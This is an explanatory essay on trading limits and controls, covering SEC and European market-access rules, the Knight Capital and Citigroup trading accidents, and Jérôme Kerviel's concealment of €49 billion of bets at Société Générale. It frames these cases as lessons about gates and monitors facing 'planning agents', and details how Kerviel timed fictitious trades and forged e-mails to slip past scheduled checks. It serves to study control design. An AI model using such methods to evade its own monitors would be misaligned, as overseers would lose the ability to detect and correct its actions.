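The SEC's first case under the rule concerned Knight Capital's runaway trading in 2012 and led to a $12 million penalty. The largest penalty under the rule by 2016 was $12.5 million, against Merrill Lynch. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), Merrill caused at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014. Its erroneous orders briefly drove two companies' shares down 99 percent, and another order moved Google's stock nearly 3 percent in less than a second.

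Merrill had limits, but for one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, it allowed a single order of 5 million shares, or about 63 days' trading. Some other limits were as high as 25 million shares. After the SEC began investigating, Merrill cut these to 50,000. The SEC also found that Merrill had violated the requirement that its chief executive provide an annual certification in 2013 and 2014. Merrill settled without admitting or denying the findings. Markets Media's *Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* reports that a group of exchanges also fined it.

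SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges* adds that many of the thresholds were selected by senior managers of the business units whose orders a tight limit would have interrupted. These managers need not have been trying to defeat the rule. If a limit blocks good orders every day and bad ones once a year, the people who deal with the complaints will tend to raise it.

By September 2016 the SEC had also penalized Goldman Sachs ($7 million), Latour Trading ($5 million), Morgan Stanley ($4 million) and Wedbush ($2.44 million) under the rule.

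More recent cases involve smaller sums and some of the same faults. FX News Group's *FINRA fines SogoTrade for alleged rule violations* describes a $75,000 settlement with a broker that had lacked adequate controls on erroneous orders since January 2018 and had failed to carry out the required annual reviews through December 2024. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm Over Deficient Documentation on Risk Controls* covers a firm that had not documented how it determined certain thresholds or why they were appropriate, so its annual reviews had little to test them against.

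A broker's settlement with the exchange Nasdaq Texas shows that faults in these checks can continue after a firm knows about them. According to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*, the unnamed broker checked orders against the stock's average daily volume but set the limit at 500 percent of that average, which it later reduced to 30 percent. The firm's predecessor had also failed to apply its price check to orders that clients amended electronically, so a client could have sent an acceptable order and then changed the price. The firm also had no system for reviewing cases in which traders overrode soft limits. In September 2023 the predecessor had settled with four self-regulatory bodies over the volume check and the overrides. It had told them that it had fixed the problems or was doing so, but the problems remained. The broker paid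 $85,000 to settle the Nasdaq Texas charges, and $225,000 in total including a similar matter.

### European rules and kill switches

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) specifies the checks in more detail than the US rule. Firms that use trading algorithms must limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated staff member restarts it. A firm may submit an order that its limits have blocked only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade, after the risk department has verified it and a designated person has authorized it. Exchanges then check orders against their own limits on price, value and volume, as set out in the FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*.

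The division between blocking and surveillance is similar. Firms must search all their orders and trades for signs of manipulation, and automated systems must produce alerts by the start of the next trading day. The Commission wanted these systems to minimize both false alarms and missed cases.

Unlike the market access rule, the regulation also applies to the trading programs. A firm must test an algorithm before using it, validate its algorithms every year and record every material change to the software. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. A broker that gives customers direct access should know enough about their intentions and trustworthiness, which it can't learn from their orders alone.

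European firms must have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their open orders. Exchanges must have one too, according to Better Regulation's text of the companion rules for trading venues. The SEC's list of required controls does not include a kill switch, but in 2022 and 2024 FINRA asked highly automated firms whether they used such controls.

A kill switch is slower than a pre-trade limit because a person or system must first detect the problem. The European rules allow five seconds for a real-time alert. In that time, the faulty program in the SEC's example would send 5,000 orders worth $30 million. A kill switch also cannot reverse trades, and it can leave a firm with half of a two-part trade, much as Citigroup was left in 2018 with a purchase and no matching sale. The regulation therefore requires firms to plan how to manage their remaining positions and to be able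 to shut down without disrupting the market.

European supervisors reviewed firms' pre-trade controls in 2024, after a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022. Most firms had such controls, but ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) describes their practices as "often divergent and not always robust". In the briefing, which isn't binding, ESMA does not regard a limit as hard if a trader can get past it by splitting the blocked order into smaller ones. ESMA also expects firms to check both the parent order and the child orders, and to keep a running total in case the splitting software gets stuck in a loop.

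Like FINRA's price comparison, checking the parent order works best when the firm's own software slices it. If a customer slices the order before sending it, the broker receives only the pieces. The firms that can check the parent order are therefore the ones that least need to infer the plan from the pieces.

ESMA also notes that some firms now use reinforcement learning, neural networks and generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional software turns into orders, often with no human involved. This resembles the arrangement Lumifer described in 2016, where the sophisticated part only made predictions. If a program instead learns from the profit on its completed trades, the limit affects what it learns, because a blocked order earns nothing. ESMA tells firms to consider the risks of AI-generated signals when they design their limits, but gives no method for doing so.

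The UK kept the European standards, and its Financial Conduct Authority was more positive about the controls it examined. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money, all of which had adequate pre-trade controls. The weaknesses were mostly in the people and systems around the controls. Some firms had not clearly defined who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff poorly understood how they worked. Some firms had invested too little in surveillance for market abuse, and some left a few people to handle many alerts. The FCA said in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a response to a freedom of information request, that it had required attestations from two of the firms to make sure they made progress.

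### How good the evidence is

Most of the evidence that these limits work comes from cases in which they were missing or far too loose. Merrill's errors got through limits set at millions of shares, so a tighter limit would probably have stopped some of them. The SEC's announcement doesn't give the sizes of the orders, so it is unclear how many. The FCA's finding is more direct but covers only ten firms. It rests on the firms' own assessments, supporting documents, a data request and meetings, and the FCA does not report testing the controls with faulty orders.

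The public record consists mainly of failures, because when a limit blocks a disastrous order, the price doesn't move and no regulator issues a fine. ESMA expects firms to record how often their controls trigger, but for their own reviews. Even published counts would be hard to interpret, since a limit that never triggers may be guarding a very reliable program or may be set far too high, such as at 63 days' trading. A single firm could tell the difference by testing whether its hard limits actually block orders, as FINRA advises. Comparing the whole market before and after the American rule would be difficult, because the rule took effect for all brokers at once and left no similar group without it.

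The record contains even less about planning agents. The cases against Merrill, SogoTrade and the Nasdaq Texas broker concern controls on erroneous orders, not customers who studied the limits and worked around them. Perhaps few traders try, since they gain little by splitting orders under a credit limit. But a trader who used an exempt order type or a forgotten credit increase would have passed every check, leaving the broker no rejected order to investigate.

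## Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022: limits that failed with no one evading them

Trading limits can fail even when nobody is trying to get past them. In August 2012, software at the American broker Knight Capital made billions of dollars of unintended share trades. In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading company, the firm behind the split order of 2018, typed a number into the wrong field. Regulators' investigations of both accidents show what each check did.

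### How 212 orders became 4 million trades

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router SMARS split parent orders from the rest of the firm into child orders and sent these to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which settled the case without Knight admitting or denying the findings, the fault lay in Power Peg, an old feature of the router. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers.

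When Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. After the move, if anything activated Power Peg, it would keep sending child orders even after the parent was complete.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing to join a new New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once turned Power Peg on. Over several days Knight installed the new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, so nobody noticed that the eighth server still had Power Peg.

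The program began on 1 August, and seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid succession, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's systems recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

Knight's staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had Power Peg, so incoming flagged orders then activated it there as well.

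In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent. The Trade reported the next day that the exchange had reviewed trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six.

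Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million, and the final figure was over $460 million. The Associated Press (2012) reported that a group of investors rescued the firm with $400 million in return for stock convertible into a 73 percent stake. The SEC added a $12 million penalty.

### Why none of Knight's checks stopped the orders

Most of Knight's checks examined orders before they reached the router. The customer interface, the order management system and the system that filled customers' orders inside the firm all had controls on erroneous orders. The 212 parent orders contained no errors at that stage, because the fault arose later. Knight had no check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

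A limit on the size of each outgoing order would probably not have helped, because the trades averaged only about 100 shares and the problem was their total. Suppose a parent order is for *Q* shares, the router has traded *e* of them, and its open child orders cover another *o*. A gate after the router could block any new child order for *q* shares unless *e* + *o* + *q* ≤ *Q*. This rule has the same form as the position limit that no agent can exceed, and the same proof applies. The gate would have stopped the eighth server as soon as its open and completed child orders added up to the parent order's size, whatever was wrong with the code.

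Power Peg's counter had once done much the same job, but it was part of the router, so a change to the router's code could disable it. A separate gate with its own records would have kept working after that change. The FCA's review of ten trading firms found that many run their pre-trade controls on an internal server, so an order that breaches a limit cannot leave the firm's gateway. ESMA's recommended running total on child orders also targets this kind of loop.

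Knight did have a price check that covered child orders. It stopped them from buying at more than 9.5 percent above the best offer, or selling at more than 9.5 percent below the best bid, at the time the router received the parent order. But the check did not apply to orders received before the market opened and meant for the opening auction, and the 212 orders were of this type. Many of the router's orders were short sales, but Knight did not mark them as such or locate shares to borrow, both of which the law requires.

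Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but these did not count open orders, so a group could still exceed its limit.

Knight's closest thing to the right check was a $2 million gross position limit on an account called the 33 Account. The account held, among other things, trades that the firm's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any parent order, which is what the eighth server was producing. A gross position adds purchases and short sales together instead of offsetting them. That was the right measure here because Knight's positions came to about $6.65 billion gross but only about $350 million net.

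Nothing connected the $2 million limit to order entry. Knight's gross position grew by about $2.5 million a second on average that morning, so an automatic stop at $2 million could have acted almost immediately. It might also have stopped the router needlessly on other days, because the account held positions from several sources. On 1 August, that mixture also kept staff from quickly identifying where the new positions were coming from.

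Senior staff noticed the positions growing when the market opened. Their monitoring tool, PMON, displayed positions after trades had happened and could not block an order. It produced no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. It also fell behind during heavy trading, which made its reports inaccurate.

Between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". The orders that triggered them were for trading before the open and were not among the 212, but the same faulty installation caused the error. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The SEC concluded that a procedure for monitoring them could have prevented the accident.

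Knight reviewed its controls before the market access rule took effect in 2011 and decided that it complied. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so it was unlikely to find a missing check.

Knight had another chance in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk kept using data from a weekend test to produce live quotes. It repaired that system but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons. As with the patches in Arbital's argument, each repair addressed the last failure and the next one came from somewhere else, although no agent at Knight was searching for gaps.

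### How a $58 million basket became $444 billion

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, Citigroup received a client's request to sell futures on an index of world shares. To offset part of the resulting risk, a trader on the Delta One desk meant to sell $58 million of European shares as a basket, a group of stocks traded together. A tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader used the desk's order system, PTE, directly. PTE has one field for a basket's dollar value and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth thousands of dollars, so this created an order to sell 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

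The trader did check the total. The field the trader looked at normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index's last closing price, but the data feed for that price was down, so the software used −1 instead. The field showed −58 million, which the trader mistook for the intended $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the order's actual total.

PTE then displayed 711 warnings in one pop-up window, with 18 lines visible at a time. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 of the warnings came from hard limits and the rest from soft limits. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override all the soft limits at once, and chose to override them without scrolling down. The hard limits still cancelled 58 of the stock orders. A final window showed the total value of the other 291, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK to confirm them.

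PTE sent these orders to CitiSmart, the system that runs Citigroup's trading algorithms. The FCA's notice traces what happened to the basket:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Entered in PTE | 349 | 444 |
| Cancelled by PTE's hard limits | 58 | 248 |
| Sent to CitiSmart | 291 | 196 |
| Refused by CitiSmart | 7 | 7 |
| Accepted for trading | 284 | 189 |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | 163 |
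| Never suspended | 42 | 24.6 |
| Actually sold | parts of 283 | 1.4 |

The two regulators' headline figures differ because they measure different stages. The Prudential Regulation Authority gives the $196 billion that left PTE. The FCA's announcement gives the $189 billion that reached the trading algorithm after CitiSmart refused seven orders because of missing data and closed markets. The $255 billion that the FCA describes as blocked is the $248 billion stopped in PTE plus the value of those seven orders.

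The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day, so most of the basket was still unsold when the trader noticed the mistake. At 9:07, a risk screen that should have shown a positive exposure of $1.075 billion showed a negative and fast-growing one of $800 million. The trader went back to PTE, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 9:10, about 14 minutes after sending it. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first sales. The regulators say only that the sales coincided with the fall, but sales of that size on a holiday morning very probably contributed to it.

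Citigroup lost $48 million. In 2024 the FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30 percent discount for settling. A German affiliate paid a further €12,975,000 for inadequate limits on its algorithmic trading, according to *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024), a notice from Germany's financial regulator, BaFin. The notice does not mention the basket. ESMA (2024) cited the May 2022 flash crash when it announced the European review of pre-trade controls.

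### A limit on the whole basket

PTE's hard limits applied separately to each stock, capping an order at $2 billion or 200 million shares. For a basket of 349 stocks, the value limit alone allowed a total of $698 billion. Because a basket is a large order already split into pieces, limiting each piece does little to restrict the total. After the accident, Citigroup cut the value limit to $250 million per stock, which would still allow about $87 billion for the same basket.

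A hard limit on the basket's total notional value would have cancelled all 349 orders. Citigroup's Delta One desk in New York had introduced such a limit in May 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion, far below the basket's $444 billion.

London's lack of a limit is much harder to excuse because New York had one. Citigroup had recognized the risk and built a limit into the same order system, and a New York desk in the same line of business had traded under it for nine years. London got its own $4 billion limit within eleven days of the accident. The FCA based its fine on the London desk's revenue since May 2013, when New York's limit began.

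London also lacked a second hard limit that would have cancelled the whole basket. PTE blocked orders above 95 percent of a stock's average daily volume when they went directly to an exchange or an outside broker, but not when they went to CitiSmart's algorithms.

The London desk had a $100 million limit on a basket's total value, but it was a soft limit. The basket triggered it, but because the index price was missing, the warning gave no value and read only, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." ("Wave notional" is Citigroup's term for the total value of a basket.) This message was at the bottom of the list of 711. Since the soft limit triggered without a price, a hard limit built the same way would presumably have worked too. But designers have to decide what a limit does when its data are missing. If the software had valued the basket at the substitute price of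 −1 per unit, the total would have been negative and therefore under any limit.

New York's $4 billion limit would not have caught every mistake. It was nearly 70 times the size of the basket the trader meant to sell, so a mistyped basket of $3 billion would have passed, even though that is twice what the algorithm sold. The FCA adds that such a limit reduces the risk of someone deliberately misusing the order system. But a trader who knew the limit could split the sale into several baskets.

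### Soft limits and alerts that nobody acts on

A soft limit works only if the person who receives the warning stops to read it. In November 2020, a Delta One trader at Citigroup dismissed a similar pop-up and sent a basket whose child orders had unwanted price limits. The trader explained that these warnings appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. When most warnings are false alarms, people get used to dismissing them and are likely to dismiss real ones too. An internal audit that year found that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides in PTE were appropriate.

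ESMA recommends requiring traders to take an active step to override a soft limit, such as re-entering the order's details. That might have helped in 2022 if the trader had needed to type the basket's dollar value. If PTE had only required the same field again, the trader might well have repeated the mistake.

Under ESMA's guidance, even a limit that blocks orders is not hard if traders can get past it by changing its settings. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed a maximum-value control about 985 times without the approval the firm's policy required, and 31 of those changes raised the limit. The Prudential Regulation Authority reports that the traders did not know they needed approval.

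Once the orders had left PTE, Citigroup depended mainly on automatic suspensions and staff who monitored alerts. One control suspended trading in a stock when its price had moved 15 percent since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and had not reviewed it since. On 2 May the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA concluded that the original 5 percent threshold would have suspended more orders.

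Within six seconds, CitiSmart also produced 284 alerts for orders worth more than $25 million each. The staff who normally watched for these were on leave, and the desk covering for them, which usually monitored clients' orders, did not escalate the alerts. While Citigroup's own sales were going through, that desk was calling trading desks inside the firm and checking newswires to find out why the market had fallen. A second team's monitoring system filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team e-mailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

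An earlier accident at Citigroup shows that a lack of alerts can be a sign of trouble. In January 2021, the firm turned off some checks in its order router because CitiSmart already performed them. A software bug also turned off the router's checks for duplicate child orders, price and volume. In May, a single client order set off a loop that generated about 600 child orders a second, and 1,066,493 in all before staff cancelled it. The exchange noticed the problem before Citigroup's monitoring staff, who had received no alerts because the check that should have produced them was off. The firm could have found the fault earlier by testing whether the router blocked duplicate orders.

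### Whether reading the software would have helped

A reviewer might have found nothing wrong with Knight's new code, since it worked on seven servers. A careful reader of the old Power Peg code might have noticed that its counter no longer worked, but Knight meant to delete that code and had little reason to study it.

The SEC suggested simpler precautions. A second technician could have checked the installation, or Knight could have retested Power Peg after moving the counter in 2005. A computer can do the first check by comparing the files on the eight servers, without understanding the trading logic. The second tests the code's outputs by running it and seeing whether it stops. A gate after the router would have offered wider protection, because it would also have caught loops with unforeseen causes.

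Looking inside the software during the accident did some harm. Knight's staff misdiagnosed the fault and spread it to seven more servers, while the firm was losing about $10 million for every minute the router ran. The staff could have disconnected the router because of the orders it was sending, without knowing why it was sending them, but Knight had given them no guidance on when to do that.

Reading Citigroup's trading algorithm would not have revealed the error, because the algorithm correctly carried out an order that the trader had entered wrongly. Anyone who knew that the trader wanted to sell $58 million of shares would have recognized a $444 billion basket as a mistake. Citigroup could have asked traders to state the intended dollar value separately and compared it with the order. This check would catch honest mistakes but not a dishonest trader, who could state a figure that matched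 the order.

Citigroup had more to gain from inspecting its controls. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticized the firm for testing each system separately and never following a trade through all of them. If testers had sent an oversized basket through a copy of the full chain of systems with the price feed disconnected, they could have found the misleading total, the warning without a value and the missing hard limit.

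Both accidents also matter for planning agents, because anyone who knows about a gap that let an accident through can exploit it deliberately. A planner could choose a morning when the monitoring staff were on leave. A repair that prevents the accident may still not stop a planner. For example, a gate after Knight's router would keep child orders within the size of their parent, but someone who wanted Knight to buy more shares could enter a larger parent order.

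## Société Générale, 2005 to 2008: a trader who planned around the checks

Unlike the staff at Knight and Citigroup, Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, was trying to get past the checks, and he succeeded for more than two years. His hidden bets reached €49 billion on a desk with a limit of €125 million, and they cost the bank €4.9 billion. The fullest account is *Mission Green* (2008), by the bank's internal inspectors. They had the bank's trading records and e-mails, but they worked for a bank that was itself under investigation, and they could not question some of the people involved.

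### A limit on the net position

Kerviel worked on a desk that sold turbo warrants. These let customers bet on a share or an index with little money down, and they expire early if the price reaches a set barrier. When the bank sold a warrant, it bought the underlying shares or index contracts so that it would neither gain nor lose when the price moved. From July 2007 Kerviel also bought warrants that other banks had mispriced and offset them with futures, which are exchange-traded contracts to buy or sell later at a price agreed now. According to Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008), traders in these businesses were allowed to bet on the market's direction only with small leftover positions, held briefly and within strict limits.

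The desk's limit applied to its net position. Buying €500 million of shares carries almost no risk if the trader also sells €500 million of futures on them, so a €125 million limit on the gross position would have stopped the desk from doing its job.

Suppose the trader buys €1 billion of futures on the DAX, the main German share index, with nothing to offset them. This position is eight times the limit. The trader then records a fictitious sale of €1 billion of DAX contracts.

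| € million | Purchase | Sale | Net | Gross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the bank's records | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| In reality | 1,000 | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the DAX falls by 10 percent, the bank loses €100 million, while its records show a loss on one trade and an equal gain on the other.

Under the net limit alone, the trick works for a purchase of any size. Let *R* be the real purchase and *F* the fictitious sale, both in millions of euros. The net limit requires *R* − *F* ≤ 125, which the trader can always satisfy by raising *F*. But raising *F* also raises the recorded gross position, *R* + *F*. If the bank also capped the gross position at *G*, the two limits together would give *R* ≤ (*G* + 125)/2. With a gross limit of €1 billion, the trader could hide a bet of at most about €560 million.

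The proof that no agent can exceed a position limit assumed that the agent could not write to the gate's records, but Kerviel could write to them. France's banking regulator found that traders on Delta One, the group of desks that included his, had very broad rights to create, change and delete trades (CECEI et Commission bancaire, *Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire*, 2008). The bank's project to remove those rights was not due to reach Delta One until 2008.

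The limit still caught positions that Kerviel left uncovered. On 24 October 2007, risk staff reported that the desk had exceeded it by €10 million because of holdings in three companies' shares. Kerviel replied and confirmed the breach. A week later, his hidden position in index futures was €30 billion.

### False entries timed to the checks

Kerviel had previously worked in the middle office, which monitors risk and checks trades. The bank stressed that he therefore knew its control procedures well, according to *Rapport au Premier ministre* (2008), a report by France's finance minister.

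He had to hide his positions and their gains and losses. The inspectors counted 947 fictitious trades that offset open positions. The figure is approximate because they identified many of the trades by suspicious features and may have included a few honest booking errors.

Once Kerviel closed a bet, he no longer had a position to offset, but he still had a profit or loss to hide. He hid it with pairs of fictitious trades, a purchase and a sale of the same quantity at different prices. On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded buying 2,266,500 shares of the solar company SolarWorld at €63 and selling them at €53. This created a false loss of €22.7 million and left his position unchanged. The inspectors counted 115 transactions of this kind.

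They also found at least nine false provisions. Provisions are adjustments to a portfolio's calculated value, normally used to correct for errors in pricing models. The bank had once checked them every day but, according to the CECEI et Commission bancaire bulletin, dropped the daily check in 2006 after automating the monthly one.

Every false entry would eventually have failed a check, because no real counterparty would confirm the trade or pay for it. Kerviel chose entries that the bank would not check for a while, and cancelled them before it did.

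| False entry | Check that could expose it |
|---|---|
| Trade with a placeholder such as "pending" instead of a counterparty | Comparison of the traders' records with the back office's |
| Trade with a subsidiary of the bank | Monthly comparison of the two companies' accounts |
| Trade starting weeks later | Confirmation with the counterparty about five days before the start |
| Provision | Review at the end of the month |

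A check at a known time guarantees only that the records look right at that time. If a trader keeps a false provision in place for 25 days of a 30-day month and removes it before the last day, a review on the last day will never find it, but a review on a random day has a 5 in 6 chance. With one random review a month, the chance of finding it within two such months is 35 in 36.

Kerviel also exploited the gaps in time between checks. When he cancelled one fictitious trade he replaced it with another, often of a different type, so there was always a false entry somewhere while he was hiding a large bet. If the bank had asked every counterparty to confirm every open trade on one unannounced day, it would very probably have caught him. That would have been a lot of work for a bank with hundreds of thousands of equity derivatives trades a day, but checking a sample of the largest trades might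 have been enough.

### From €10 million to €49 billion

Kerviel started small and stayed fairly small for a year and a half.

| Date | Hidden position |
|---|---|
| July 2005 | About €10 million, in shares of the insurer Allianz |
| August 2006 | About €140 million, in shares |
| End of February 2007 | €2.6 billion, in DAX futures |
| End of March 2007 | €5.6 billion |
| 19 July 2007 | More than €30 billion |
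| 31 October 2007 | €30 billion, in index futures |
| 31 December 2007 | None in index futures |
| 18 January 2008 | €49 billion, in index futures |

His large positions in 2007 were bets that share prices would fall. At one point that year he was down more than €2.5 billion, according to *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, a news article on the inspectors' interim findings. He finished the year €1.5 billion ahead. In January 2008 he bet that prices would rise, and they fell. The bank discovered the position on 20 January and sold it over the next three days in very turbulent markets, losing €6.4 billion. Subtracting the 2007 profit gives the net loss of €4.9 billion.

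The inspectors found no sign that Kerviel had taken money from the bank, but he moved some of the hidden profit into his official results. Those results came to €43 million for 2007, six times the previous year's. He asked for a bonus of €600,000 for 2007 and obtained €300,000.

### How staff closed the alerts

The internal alerts about Kerviel's trades listed in the inspectors' interim report add up to 75. The final report has 74, of which 39 were directly linked to the fraud, 25 were indirectly linked and 10 had no established link. Press accounts, including *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, put the number at 93, which the inspectors' tables do not support.

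The inspectors found only three cases in which staff broke the bank's procedures when handling these alerts. In June 2007, for example, accountants followed the procedure when they compared the bank's records with those of its subsidiary ClickOptions and found that Kerviel's trades had produced differences of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion in earnings. They asked the operations department for an explanation, as required, and accepted the explanation that someone had recorded the wrong counterparty. They didn't inform a manager because the procedure didn't require it.

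PwC (2008), which reviewed the bank's controls, concluded that staff had confused clearing up discrepancies with checking whether the explanations for them were true. When someone queried a fictitious trade, Kerviel would cancel it, which removed the discrepancy. Jean-Pierre Mustier, the head of the investment bank, told Sawyer in *SG moves on from Kerviel* that Kerviel would then re-enter the trade as another product, which a different part of the back office checked.

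A cancellation should have prompted someone to ask whether the cancelled trade had been a real hedge. If it had, the desk now had a large open position and needed another hedge. If it had not, someone had to explain why the trade was in the records. But the back office's job was to make two sets of records match, and they matched once the trade was cancelled.

When a cancellation was not enough, Kerviel offered explanations, and on seven occasions he supported them with forged e-mails that appeared to come from other banks or brokers. The inspectors later exposed the forgeries by searching the bank's e-mail archive, which held no such incoming messages. The staff checking Kerviel relied on the documents he gave them, although they could have requested the same search or telephoned the supposed senders.

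### What exposed him

At the end of 2007 Kerviel hid €1.5 billion of profit using eight fictitious forwards, which are privately agreed versions of futures. He named ClickOptions as the counterparty. Trades that appeared in only one company's books would have drawn questions during the year-end accounting, so in early January he had the counterparty changed to an outside broker and supplied a false confirmation.

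The eight trades now counted in the bank's calculation of how much it could lose if an outside counterparty failed to pay, and the bank had no agreement requiring this broker to post collateral. On 7 January the calculation gave such a large figure that staff suspected an error. One of them asked Kerviel about it and later admitted not understanding his answer. On 9 January he cancelled the trades, and the next day he replaced them with a false provision of almost €1.5 billion. The alert disappeared and staff closed the matter.

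However, the accounting department had received a copy of the data on 8 January to calculate how much capital regulators required the bank to hold. Cancelling the eight trades did not remove them from that copy, and they stood out again when the department produced its first results on 15 January.

Kerviel kept adapting. After learning that the missing collateral agreement was the problem, he said at a meeting on 17 January that the trades were really with a different bank, which greatly reduced the capital figure. The next day he sent a forged e-mail to prove it. That evening, a manager who knew someone at the other bank offered to phone on Saturday. The other bank's answer showed that the trades were fictitious, and by Sunday the investigators had found the €49 billion position.

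The capital calculation was not designed to detect fraud, but it exposed Kerviel because it used records he could no longer change and because someone finally asked a question he could not answer. The trades it flagged concealed the previous year's profit, not the bet that was about to lose €6.4 billion.

### Other outputs that would have revealed the bets

The bank had plenty of other evidence that it could have used without any insight into Kerviel's thinking. The most obvious was his gross position, which grew with every fictitious offsetting trade. The bank had no gross limit for the desk and no limit on positions held within the day. It argued that net limits were suitable for tracking market risk, and the CECEI et Commission bancaire decision accepted that this might be true. But net limits do not identify very large trades that commit the bank and could expose it to other kinds of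 risk.

Traders who hold futures must lodge a deposit, which grows with the position. The bank's broker, Fimat, sent a daily statement listing the deposit required for each account, and one account served only Kerviel's main trading unit. From April 2007, this unit accounted for an average of a quarter of the net deposits that the equity derivatives division owed Fimat in Frankfurt, and for as much as 60 percent in early November. The staff who arranged the deposits checked only the total and did not know who the account belonged to. A monthly breakdown of the costs went to a manager five levels above Kerviel.

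Totals would have been much less useful. The bank settled its daily gains and losses on futures in one payment for each clearing house, and the inspectors found no direct correlation between those payments and Kerviel's positions until mid-January 2008. Some other units also had cash balances of more than €1 billion, so his unit's balances were abnormal only in relation to the work he was supposed to be doing.

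The bank did not monitor cancelled trades, although Kerviel's concealment depended on them. Monitoring them was difficult because staff cancelled thousands of trades a day for ordinary reasons. Mustier told Sawyer that the bank needed very specific filters, because with too many alerts it "would not check anything thoroughly". A filter for large cancelled trades with no named counterparty, grouped by trader, would probably have been specific enough.

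The derivatives exchange Eurex wrote to the bank twice in November 2007 about Kerviel's trading. In one question, it mentioned the purchase of 6,000 DAX futures in two hours, worth nearly €1.2 billion, or almost ten times the desk's limit. The compliance department asked Kerviel for an explanation and passed it on to Eurex. His manager received the correspondence and did not react.

The simplest fix would have been to leave unconfirmed trades out of the net position. That would have excluded Kerviel's false sales but still counted his futures, which were real. The €125 million limit would then have exposed him by early 2007 at the latest. It would also have caused false alarms, because genuine hedges take time to confirm too.

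### Whether he would have adapted again

Investigators listed the missing checks after they knew what Kerviel had done, so the list may overstate how well better output rules would have worked without knowledge of his intentions. He had chosen his methods to suit the checks in place and would have adapted to different ones. If the bank had monitored cancellations, he could have kept false trades alive for longer and cancelled fewer of them. A gross limit for each portfolio might have led him to spread his positions across several portfolios, and the bank later found that he had used dozens.

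Still, adapting would have helped him more against some checks than others. The net limit and the comparison of front-office and back-office entries relied on the bank's own records, which he could edit. But someone had to lodge a deposit for him to hold €30 billion of exchange-traded futures, and the broker kept its own record of the amount. An alarm on each account's deposits would have forced him to make smaller bets or trade somewhere else, whether or not he knew about the alarm. He might have moved to private contracts with other banks, but those banks would also have kept records, and many would have demanded collateral.

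Staff repeatedly asked Kerviel what his trades were for, and his answers closed their inquiries, so asking about his reasoning gave the bank very little protection. Reading messages that he didn't expect them to see would have been more useful. On 31 December 2007 his trading assistant sent him an e-mail with the subject line "Valo JK + EUR 1,464,129,513". That figure was within 2 percent of the hidden profit that the inspectors later calculated, and anyone who compared it with his official results would have known something was wrong.

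### Supervision and the suspected accomplice

Kerviel may have had help. The February 2008 interim report found no evidence of an accomplice, but by May the inspectors suspected his assistant, a middle-office employee who was supposed to provide an initial check on him. The assistant had entered almost 15 percent of the fictitious trades and seven provisions of more than €50 million each. The inspectors could not question the assistant because of the criminal investigation, and left the courts to decide whether the two had colluded. Only Kerviel stood trial. Even an unwitting assistant would have weakened the checks, because other departments treated the middle office's explanations as independent when some only repeated what Kerviel had said.

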